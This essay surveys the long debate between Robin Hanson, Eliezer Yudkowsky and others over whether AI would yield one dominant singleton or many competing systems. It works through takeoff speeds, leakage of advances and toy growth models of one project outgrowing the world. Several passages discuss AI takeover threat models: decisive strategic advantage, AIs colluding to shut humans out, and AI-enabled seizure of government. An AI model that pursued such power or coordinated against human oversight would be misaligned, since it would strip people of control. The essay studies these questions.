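# The economists' case that AI risk thinking neglects a world of many competing AIs

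## The singleton picture and the economists who doubted it

Much of the early writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describes a future in which one system, or the group that controls it, ends up running the world, so that everyone's safety depends on that system's goals. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that many organisations will probably build many AIs, which will compete for customers and operate under law much as firms and workers do now. He also thinks that safety research designed around one dominant AI is misdirected. His opponents, chiefly the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have answered him at length, and parts of the dispute remain open.

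### Singletons and the alternatives

The usual term for a world under one controlling power is Bostrom's "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

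Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), and a moral code that everyone finds it in their interest to follow and enforce. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Whether AIs form a singleton therefore depends on whether an authority can overrule all of them, not on how many there are.

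Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", but that all of them could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. One of his examples came from Hanson, whose 1998 model of space colonisation predicted that rival colonists would burn up common resources unless a singleton restrained them. But Bostrom also saw a risk in having all the eggs in one basket. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections because it has no neighbours. Bostrom made this argument, which is very close to the economists' own case for competition, three years before Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky.

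The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AIs, or groups that own AIs, hold power and none can overrule the rest. For example, a dozen companies in different countries might run AIs of similar ability, with none able to shut the others down. Raemon and Dakara use a looser definition in *Multipolar Scenarios*, which requires only that no single AI or agent takes over the world.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Chess and Go are small-scale examples. According to *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, machines took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating all humans. A general takeoff would be the same change in nearly every kind of mental work. It could be quick or slow, and could happen across the whole economy or inside one project.

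In a local explosion, or "foom", a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources improves its AI so fast that the project soon becomes more powerful than everyone else combined. For example, a laboratory with a thousandth of the world's computers might work on its AI for a month and then be able to out-invent all other laboratories, firms and governments put together.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. A state would have one if its AI could disable every other country's weapons before anyone could respond. If the state declined to use that advantage, no singleton would form. Bostrom thought a decisive technological lead could plausibly produce a singleton because the leader could stop others from catching up. He added that the singleton might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

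### The argument that the critics attack

In the argument Hanson disputes, an AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. The first project to build such an AI gets far ahead before its rivals can copy or buy its advances. Its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage. The AI uses that advantage to determine everyone's future according to its aims, or its owners do so according to theirs if they still control it. Alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend, would have to succeed before then, because afterwards nobody would have the power to correct a mistake.

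Hanson gave his own version of this chain in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette. Panickssery (2023) reproduces the passage in a linkpost. In his version, an AI finds a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method. The method works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude of gain. Along the way the AI changes from a tool into an agent with its own goals, and those goals change radically as it grows. Hanson put the probability of all this at "much less than one percent". He argued that very large sudden advances are rare, as are techniques that improve abilities across the board and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. A technique with all three properties would be rarer still. He also thought that owners who test and monitor a very profitable AI would notice if its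 goals were changing.

An estimate of this kind depends on how independent the rare things are. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the linkpost, pointed out that the first two seem closely related, since an ability to improve oneself would produce fast progress. To use invented numbers, if each of the three properties had one chance in ten and they were independent, the combination would have one chance in a thousand. If the first always brought the second with it, the combination would have one chance in a hundred. Hanson's list also includes a change in the AI's goals, which the argument doesn't need, because an AI whose goals were wrong from the start would be as dangerous as one whose goals changed later.

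Hanson's opponents now make a case that depends less on a single winner. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, makes five main claims: AI ability does not stop at the human level; superintelligent AIs would very likely pursue goals; those goals would very likely be the wrong ones; building such AIs would be lethally dangerous; and a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still avert the catastrophe. It also predicts a quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence, but none of the five claims requires one AI to outrun all the others. Refuting the local explosion would therefore not refute these claims unless competition could also contain AIs with bad aims.

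### Thirty years of the argument

Hanson held his side of the dispute before the debate that made it known. He had already spent nine years in AI research when he published *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). The essay argued that uploads, his word then for working software copies of particular human brains, could multiply as fast as factories could build hardware for them, and that their wages would fall steeply. He thought a ban would only delay this, because without a world government or strong agreements between states, some country would develop uploads anyway. He described a sharp transition that did not end with a single mind in control. Instead, the uploads took out loans, competed for jobs and evolved under market pressure. He also already had an answer to the fear of revolt, which was that many groups could seize power by force if they coordinated but rarely do, partly because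 the members of a winning coalition have to worry about which of them will be targeted next.

In a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. James Miller, another economist, and Carl Shulman wrote guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to the wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, collected the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which runs to more than 700 pages and includes a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on the dynamics of takeoff.

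Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and brought the singleton picture to a much larger public. It has a chapter on decisive strategic advantage and a later one on multipolar scenarios, so safety thinkers did consider a world of many AIs, but Hanson can fairly say that the singleton case got most of the attention. In 2016 he published *The Age of Em*, a book about the upload economy he had sketched in 1994.

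In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson also said that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. He opened *Foom update* (Hanson 2022) with the general reason, which is that attempts to control a thing usually depend on its details. He argued that people in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts.

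Hanson still expects rapid change. In a recap of his views, which a critic quotes in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, some time in the next few centuries. Afterwards the economy might double every few months, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. Doubling every fifteen years means growth of a little under 5 per cent a year, while doubling every three months would multiply the economy sixteenfold in a year. He expects the world as a whole to speed up in this way, with AI as a likely cause, and denies that one project would do so alone.

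Hanson returned to the subject in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue. Thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, and Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a blog post published a few days before the Quillette essay, Hanson argued that fast cultural change would give us descendants with alien values even without AI. He granted that older humans' property rights are less likely to survive if one AI improves explosively by itself than if the whole world changes together. But even in the second case, he wrote, a peaceful retirement would be "far from assured" if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years do now.

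Hanson's main interest has since moved to cultural drift and the history of morality, which take up most of his blog in the autumn of 2026. "Don't Other AIs", a post of 25 September, returns to the complaint that opened the Quillette essay, that people treat AIs as a hostile out-group.

### Who else doubts the singleton

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, commented on the debate on the economics site Econlib in September 2013, when the e-book appeared. He agreed with Hanson "conditionally", saying that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places, with no dramatic advantage for whoever moved first. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He observed that clever adults do not get steadily cleverer, and that even people who devote their lives to studying intelligence fail to raise their own. He added that self-reinforcing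 processes eventually level off.

Both of Caplan's reasons are weak, as his readers explained in the comments. Programmers rewrite software every day, but people cannot rewrite their own brains. And a process that must level off somewhere may do so far above the human range. Even a mind that ran a hundred times faster than ours would be very different from us. Caplan's rule was to believe it when he saw it. Since 2013, people have seen AI go, in the words of *My AI Opinions*, from "dumber than a child" to "expert level" within a few years in many fields. That is still short of superintelligence, but it counts against the part of his view that Hanson does not share. It has little bearing on his conditional claim about where the progress happens.

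So even two economists from the same department who both reject the local explosion disagree about what to expect instead. Economic theory doesn't all support one side either. Arms races and the overuse of common resources are standard examples of harmful competition, and Bostrom used both to argue for a singleton.

Doubts about the single dominant AI also come from outside economics. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet. Mark S. Miller, a senior fellow of the Foresight Institute, accepts that superintelligence is dangerous and considers a superintelligent singleton the greatest danger. In a four-hour discussion with Yudkowsky, described in the Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*,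 he argued against an international ban on building superintelligence because he thinks a ban would make a singleton more likely.

### Four claims that need separate arguments

In a few pages, the Quillette essay predicts that many organisations will supply many AIs and that law and competition will push those organisations to make their AIs behave. It concludes that a moratorium would be a mistake. This argument contains at least four claims, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the next.

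The claim that many AIs are more likely than one is a forecast about how the technology will arrive. It depends on lumpiness, which is how much progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones, and on leakage, which is the spread of one project's advances to its rivals through sale, publication, staff moves, copying or theft. If progress is smooth and advances leak quickly, no project gets far ahead. This claim is the easiest of the four to test because the history of technology and the present AI industry provide direct evidence.

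Hanson argues that competition limits harm because an AI's makers and their customers suffer most of the losses when it misbehaves, so they have reason to test and monitor it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to the linkpost, accepted that a local explosion was not the most likely danger but still expected disaster. He imagined a multipolar world in which one state orders a very capable cyberwarfare agent to weaken an enemy. The agent follows its instructions to the letter, kills millions by wrecking transport and power systems, and provokes retaliation in kind. Hanson's essay also includes a case where a coalition of many AIs and their allies seizes other people's property and most humans die, though he thinks fear of legal punishment and later revolutions makes this unlikely.

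A competitive world might not last. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thought this more likely true than not. He pointed to the long growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. The hypothesis doesn't require the singleton to arrive during takeoff, so Hanson could be right about the first decades of advanced AI and Bostrom right about what follows. The AIs might also end the competition themselves. According to a commenter on a linkpost of Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson finds it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge to escape the checks of competition, while Yudkowsky holds that superintelligences could coordinate in ways that shut humans out.

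The last claim, that safety work should change, is a judgement about priorities and does not follow from the other three. Someone who expects many AIs may still want alignment research, since each developer needs its own systems to do as it intends. Someone who thinks a singleton is likely may conclude, as Mark Miller does, that the urgent task is to prevent one. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, treats safety as a separate question and suggests that multipolar outcomes are safer because humans are less likely to lose power in them. If that is right, policymakers have reason to try to influence the number of AIs, and they cannot choose a target just by forecasting the most likely number.

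## What one AI project would need to outgrow the world

Hanson's forecast of many AIs rests on an argument about growth rates. A project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources can end up with more than everyone else combined only if it grows faster than they do for long enough. Hanson gave his fullest reasons for doubting that a project would do this in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

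### Hanson's premises

Hanson used "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks. He thought that brains and computers both do such tasks by combining modules that each do a small job well. Programmers make software better by improving modules, adding new ones and finding new ways to combine them. He found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at nearly everything, but he could not accept that one machine might go, within weeks, from losing to a single person with ordinary tools to taking over the world.

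To outgrow the world, one AI project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying hard to innovate. If a laboratory doubles the ability of its AI in a year while the software on sale elsewhere also doubles, the laboratory ends the year no further ahead. Bostrom's book has a graph in which an AI's ability climbs past two flat lines, one for a person with the tools available in a developed country and one for humanity as a whole. Hanson pointed out that those tools include all the software anyone can buy. The lines can be flat only if the project shares nothing and everyone else makes little progress in the meantime.

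Hanson accepted that better software makes it easier to write still better software, and may speed up hardware too. But this feedback also helps outsiders, so a project gains on the world only to the extent that the feedback is stronger inside the project than outside it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who later took over the gradualist side of the argument, added a reason to expect the feedback to be widespread. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Many firms would then be growing faster by using the mediocre kind before anyone had the great kind.

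A project could try to keep its improvements to itself, but Hanson objected that this would lose it revenue. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next project and lets other people build on the work. A secretive project denies its rivals that help but has to fund its growth another way.

He also thought the job too broad for a small team. A system that innovates well across all mental tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a system far ahead of everyone else's would need thousands of much better ones. He thought that projects the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not produce that much. Specialising in innovation itself would not help, in his view, because being better at learning means being better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. This argument assumes that no single advance can improve many abilities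 at once, which is harder to defend now that one training run can make a large network better at many tasks.

Hanson illustrated the argument with a blacksmith. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a smith forging an industry, carrying it into the town square and ordering everyone to bow down. Real industry took thousands of inventions and needs thousands of people in thousands of places. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that intelligence is a single object somebody might invent. But it applies less well to software that can do skilled work and run as many copies, because a blacksmith could not make more trained blacksmiths by copying himself.

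### The advantages of depending on others

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists expect too much autarky, or economic independence, from the machines and colonies they imagine. Human cells make most of what they need, as small tribes did until a few centuries ago, so people tend to picture a future made up of similarly self-sufficient units. But the modern world is rich because people and places specialise and trade, and Hanson doubted that anyone would give this up.

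One of his examples was the "genie" factory, a machine the size of a refrigerator that would use molecular nanotechnology, which builds objects atom by atom, to make any ordinary product, and even copies of itself, from a design and a few chemicals. When he wrote, manufacturing took about 15 per cent of economic output, and its machines and buildings about 5 per cent. Control over atoms directly promised to make only the machines and buildings cheap. To save the rest of the cost of manufacturing, engineers would also have to automate quality control, waste handling and error correction, and fit all of it into one device.

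Hanson applied the same test to a "local singularity", his name then for the local explosion. He said this would require a technology that is very powerful and autonomous, so that progress in the field depends only on advances in the field, and a small group can keep producing them at will. He knew of no such technology. In earlier times, when regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly. He granted that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that connected groups were too, and were still far ahead.

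He said that people would not choose self-sufficiency if it cost more than it was worth, not that it was physically impossible. AI might greatly reduce that cost. A software company hires engineers and uses programs and research produced by others. With an AI that could do the work of the engineers and researchers, it would no longer need most of this outside help, although it would still need chips and electricity.

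Hanson reposted parts of the essay during the 2008 debate. In the comments he added that automation does not require local production, since different groups could each automate one step and ship the parts to each other. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised processors, even though sending information costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing, and the example now looks weaker, since most people who use advanced AI send their requests to specialised chips in distant data centres. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably each well suited to present conditions, and asked whether anyone knew which way those conditions would change.

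### Yudkowsky's reply: bring the suppliers inside

Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson about the obstacle for most technologies. Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s, didn't come close to dominating anything, even though the team built its tools partly to help it build better ones. Yudkowsky answered in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that Engelbart got nearly all his progress from outside. If a team becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress rises by half of 1 per cent if it creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and by 45 per cent if it creates 90 per cent. A project therefore has to do most of the work that its own improvement depends on if it is to outgrow the world.

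His post "Total Nano Domination" describes what might happen if one did. It starts with nanotechnology, because a factory that builds from atoms could make its own parts and solar cells. Even so, Yudkowsky thought that countries might develop such factories at about the same time. A factory can make 25 per cent of itself, then 50, 90 and 99 per cent, so one country need not suddenly have self-copying machines while the others have nothing. The leading country would also have to design and debug its weapons, and a week's lead might not be long enough.

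He was more worried about the next stage, when research would run on the machines. He imagined a race to develop emulations, or "ems" (a later name for Hanson's uploads). Suppose nanotechnology can turn any new computer design into hardware at once, and ems run at 10,000 times human speed. One state discovers how to make its ems think 50 per cent faster, and does so 50 minutes before anyone else.

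In 50 minutes, the rivals' ems, running at 10,000 times human speed, do about 347 days of research. The leading state's ems, which run 50 per cent faster, do almost a year and a half. Yudkowsky supposed that they might use the extra half year to find two more improvements of 50 per cent each. By the time the rivals have the first improvement, the leader has three, and its ems run at 3.4 times their original speed against the rivals' 1.5. Its lead in speed has grown from 50 per cent to 125 per cent within the hour. In today's computer industry, the same discovery would matter much less at first, because somebody would have to build a new chip factory before it had any effect.

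Yudkowsky acknowledged that a small lead would not always grow. If the first ems ran at a hundredth of human speed because computers were still slow, a 50-minute lead would be worth 30 seconds of thought. The lead would also not grow if the groups traded all their advances, or if each got most of its research from outside. He claimed that races become less stable as competitors bring their supply chains and research in-house, but accepted that other forces might keep such a race stable. He also did not expect this future, because he thought someone would first use such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI.

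He expected the effect to be stronger with AI, for several reasons. AI research would feed back into itself more directly. The world would already have a large stock of computing power that nobody knew how to use well, so an AI that learned how could improve without waiting for new hardware. He thought single insights would play a larger part than in nanotechnology and would open bigger gaps between projects. He also expected AIs of different designs to have great difficulty trading improvements. Two AIs that look at the same apple may form concepts that are, in effect, in different languages. An AI that can rewrite its own code could change itself more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI built on other principles.

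Later events have contradicted the last of these reasons. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives several examples of AI advances leaking to competitors. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing done per question. The announcement alone made similar systems much easier for others to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek copied American training techniques for its model R1 and improved on them. Developers can also train their own models on the output of any AI whose owner sells access to it. None of this required the AIs to exchange concepts, because people read the papers, tried the products and worked out the method.

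### Smooth ground, steep ground and cliffs

In a comment during the debate, Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape, which differ in what happens when projects share their advances and when they do not.

| Landscape | If projects share | If projects keep secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No project dominates | No project dominates |
| Somewhat steep | The leader makes only a small part of the progress and cannot dominate | One project's lead compounds until it dominates the others |
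| Cliffs, or progress that is naturally hard to share | One project may still make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over | The same |

He thought nanotechnology was probably on somewhat steep ground and AI on ground with cliffs. Expectations matter most on steep ground, because projects that fear a single winner stop sharing, which makes a single winner more likely. An agreement to share offers much less protection where there are cliffs, because a member could watch what the others published, hold back its own results and leave when it was ready.

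Hanson, who had just warned in "Total Tech Wars" against treating technologies as wars, replied that people can make almost any technology look like a contest with one winner by expecting others to treat it as one. He said that anyone who thought AI was far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology needed a very good argument, which he had not yet seen. Yudkowsky's classification of AI does depend on a further claim, that single discoveries in AI can be very large.

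Hanson's and Yudkowsky's odds were closer than the length of their debate suggests. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10 per cent. Someone who agreed with Hanson that this was unlikely could still think a 1 in 200 chance justified a good deal of preparation.

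### How fast is fast enough?

A simple model shows how much growth the argument needs. It is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats the ability to get things done as one quantity and assumes that growth rates stay constant. Let s be the project's share of the world total at the start, d_p the time in which the project doubles, and d_w the time in which the rest of the world doubles. After a time t, the project has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d_p) and the rest of the world by 2^(t/d_w). The two are equal when

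t = log₂((1 − s)/s) ÷ (1/d_p − 1/d_w)

The fraction divides the number of doublings the project has to gain on the world by the number it gains per unit of time.

A project that starts with one millionth of the world total must double about 20 more times than the rest of the world to reach parity. To do that in four weeks while the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years, it must double about every 1.4 days. If its advances leak and the rest of the world starts doubling every 2 days, the same project, still doubling every 1.4 days, needs about 93 days. If leakage lets everyone else grow as fast as the project, it never catches up, however fast that is.

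| Rest of the world doubles every | Time to parity from one millionth | Time to parity from 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 28 days | 6 days |
| 2 days | 93 days | 20 days |
| 1.5 days | 419 days | 89 days |
| 1.4 days | never | never |

A share of 5 per cent is 50,000 times larger than one millionth, yet it cuts the waiting time by a factor of less than five, because the project still has to gain more than four doublings on the rest of the world. The larger share makes a big difference to the growth rate a project needs. If the world doubles every 15 years, a project that has two years to reach parity would have to double about every five and a half months if it started with 5 per cent, and every 36 days if it started with one millionth. To reach parity in four weeks from 5 per cent, it would have to double every 6.6 days.

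Yudkowsky said in the debate that even a two-year foom would support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years might be difficult but not unprecedented.

The two men also disagreed about how much growth the scenario required. Hanson put it at more than 20 orders of magnitude, or over 60 doublings, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Six orders of magnitude is 20 doublings, about what a project that starts at one millionth needs in the model. Hanson was measuring something closer to economic output, and he assumed that the AI would begin with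 far less ability than one person. Even an AI equal to one person among ten billion would need 33 doublings, which is one every 20 hours for four weeks.

Parity is a rough marker for takeover. A project with 10 per cent of the world's output might take over if it had a unique weapon, and an alliance might still stop one with 60 per cent. The constant growth rates also leave out trade between the project and the rest of the world. But the model is useful for locating the main disagreement. Hanson thinks the two growth rates would stay close, while Yudkowsky thinks research done inside the project would drive them apart.

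### Can a gradual takeoff produce a winner?

A project might not need an explosion. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead of ordinary length could be enough. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that for much of history a 30-year lead in technology was not enough for a country to conquer a rival, but that since the Industrial Revolution it probably has been. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required should shrink in proportion, to between about four months and three years. Technological leads of that length are fairly common, so an AI project that began with one and kept it for a few years might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

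The historical step is open to an objection much like Hanson's point about autarky, because the value of a lead depends partly on the world around the leader. The Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910, would have had far better weapons than its neighbours, but it would have lost the foreign trade and transport networks its army relied on.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious fault. In January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the claim that the leader could easily keep its lead, because he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project relies on its own ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If the leader instead gets 90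 per cent of its new ideas from public sources, those ideas also speed up its rivals, and its lead in time shrinks.

Made-up figures show how this damages the argument. Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. It needs a 30-year lead, or 3,000 ideas, for a decisive advantage. Progress then becomes ten times faster, and almost all the additional ideas are public. The leader now needs a lead of only three years, but its rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, so its 300 secrets put it less than four months ahead. Faster progress has left it with a tenth of the lead it needs, the same as before.

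Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion altogether. He thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company would not have to defeat the United States in a war if its AI made its lobbying and political campaigns so much more effective that it could take over the government. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war, but not that a company could.

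Whether leaks would speed up along with everything else is still in dispute. Kokotajlo and Davidson debated this in August 2025, in the comments on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Kokotajlo argued that engineers take apart a rival's product at human speed, so a country advancing 100 times faster than normal would have moved on before they finished. He added that human spies would have nobody to recruit in a laboratory staffed by AIs. Davidson replied that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should make copying at least 100 times faster too, since the copier has a finished product to study.

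Kokotajlo and Davidson had been imagining different scenarios. Kokotajlo was picturing superintelligent AIs on one side and human engineers on the other. He agreed that if the other countries had their own superintelligent workforce, technology would spread almost as fast as it advanced. Davidson thought it quite plausible that a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff would leave the followers' AIs too weak to copy products in time. Whether one project could outgrow the world therefore depends more on how good the second-best AI is than on how many AIs there are, since even a hundred competitors would do little to hold back the leader if they all lagged far behind it.

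Suppliers might still hold the leading project back. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the leader's profits, or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could buy ASML, pay ASML's own suppliers to switch sides, or steal ASML's data. Davidson accepted that a superintelligent AI might find ways past a supplier, but he thought it would usually be faster to cooperate and share the gains.

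Kokotajlo also answered Hanson's point about revenue, arguing that a company could outgrow the world by trading with it. The company could sell drugs, games, software and advice made by its AI, spend the money on raw materials and labour for its own robot factories, and keep its best AI for itself. AI companies already sell access to models without handing them over, so they can keep a model secret and still earn money from it. But customers' records of the model's answers can be used to train a rival model.

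### Why a large country has better odds than a small project

Most of the model above assumes steady growth rates, but advanced AI might make growth accelerate. Forethought considers an economy in which AIs and robots do all the work, so that more output pays for more workers, who produce more output. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. Suppose two economies grow this way without trading or copying each other, and one starts twice as large. By the time the larger one's output becomes infinite in the equation, the smaller one's has only doubled. Real economies would reach physical limits first, but an early lead could still become enormous.

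This helps whoever is already large. A project with one millionth of the world economy would be among the slowest growers under such a rule, so it would need a different advantage. Trade changes the result for large countries too, because countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world would outgrow it if those countries traded freely with each other and had the same technology. Davidson concluded that a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. He thought the United States might reach that share through a lead in AI, and that it and its allies together already have it.

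It would also have to stop its technology from spreading. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to factories in Germany, for example, and the new robots would be built there. Davidson tentatively thought the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent this spread. He thought such an effort might come from an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized power.

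Davidson imagined a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machines, buildings and other physical capital, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. He first estimated that such capital would double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to catch up, even if nobody else's capital grew. He later judged faster doubling more plausible, provided that the AI's software had first improved in a rapid burst. He still thought a company was less likely than a country to outgrow everyone else, but he found the chance surprisingly real.

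### Where each side has to hold its ground

Hanson's case is strongest for chips, factories, energy and suppliers, which are slow to build, spread across many countries, and hard for an AI project to do without. His case is much weaker when he claims that better software would speed up further progress nearly as much outside a project as inside it. That claim was reasonable when every company hired from the same pool of human researchers. It would fail if one company's AIs did most of its research, were far better than the AIs anyone else could use, and stayed that way for a substantial part of the takeoff. For Hanson to be right, advances would have to leak to other projects at the speed of AI research, and the speed at which people copy things today is only partial evidence that they would.

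Yudkowsky has to defend more assumptions. His project must create most of its own progress and find enough computing power already available. It must also keep its methods from its rivals and avoid interference until its lead is decisive. The claim that AIs of different designs would be unable to share improvements was meant to show that keeping those methods secret would be easy. Without that claim, he needs the project either to keep them secret deliberately or to make a discovery so large that it wins before anyone can copy it.

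Kokotajlo's argument requires a leader that already does a large part of the world's relevant research, and followers whose AIs are too weak to catch up by copying. It doesn't require the leading project to be tiny or the explosion to happen within weeks. He expects the argument to be tested soon. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who wrote up an interview with him in 2026, his median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. His group, the AI Futures Project, has proposed replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, partly to keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

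## Whether AI progress comes in large jumps or small steps

Even a project that could not keep its methods secret for long might outgrow the world if it made one large enough discovery. The chance of that depends on lumpiness, or how much progress comes from a few large advances. Suppose a project's AI software has to become 1,000 times more efficient before the project can outgrow the world. If each advance improves efficiency by 2 per cent, that takes about 350 advances, and a team that keeps ten of them to itself is only 22 per cent ahead. If one advance supplies the whole gain, the team that finds it is 1,000 times ahead until somebody copies it.

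Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. Hanson gave AI Impacts the example of an AI that experts expect in two centuries. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has a half per cent chance of arriving next year, which he agreed would be a reason to prepare now. If it depends on a long series of small advances, it might come 10 per cent early or late, but almost certainly not next year.

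### Hanson's evidence from other fields

Hanson considers citations one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness. He told AI Impacts that their distribution looks much the same in every academic field, and that the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of the total. He also mentioned a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps in speed or energy efficiency make up a small part of the total improvement. He said researchers studying innovation in general have found many small advances and a few bigger ones, and that the big ones usually need many small additions before they work.

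He described these patterns in general terms and didn't say how small a "relatively small fraction" was. Citations are also an indirect measure, because they show how often researchers mention an idea, not how much it improves a machine. A local explosion needs only one exceptional advance, so the size of the largest advance matters more than the size of a typical one. Hanson suggested a better test in another post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that anyone who thinks AI software is unusually lumpy should compile a formal dataset of software projects and innovations, which could be used to estimate the chance of a local explosion.

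His wider case is a list of fifteen reasons in *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Four of them concern the economics of research:

- Society may underfund research, but not vastly.
- Most economic progress does not come from basic research.
- Most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.
- Intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work.

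All four claims are empirical, but Hanson cites studies only for the one about funding. Romeo Stevens, a reader, complained that Hanson's sources tend to support much weaker claims than the ones he flatly asserts, and Muehlhauser agreed. The claims about basic research and geniuses still seem reasonable for human economies. The claim about funding looks weaker for AI, where investors now spend far more than they did in 2016. The claim about intelligence compares people with one another, so it is a poor guide to software that could run thousands of copies of a good researcher.

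### What the human brain shows

Seven more of the reasons concern brains and minds. Hanson wrote that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that the difference at first let humans innovate faster without making them directly better at tasks. In his account, humans then succeeded mainly by sharing culture, and a small change in the brain could have been enough to get them past the threshold for doing so. He added that people are bad at most mental tasks their ancestors did not need, that many human biases are useful adaptations to social life, and that very smart AIs will have biases too. He also thought that many brain modules contribute to each task, which would explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

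Scientists can test the claims about brain structure and task performance directly, but the account of how humans overtook other primates is a reconstruction of prehistory. The point about unfamiliar tasks now supports Hanson's opponents' case, because machines have plenty of room to overtake people in fields such as mathematics and programming. His prediction about biases has held up so far, since language models make systematic errors of their own, but an AI with biases could still be far ahead of its rivals.

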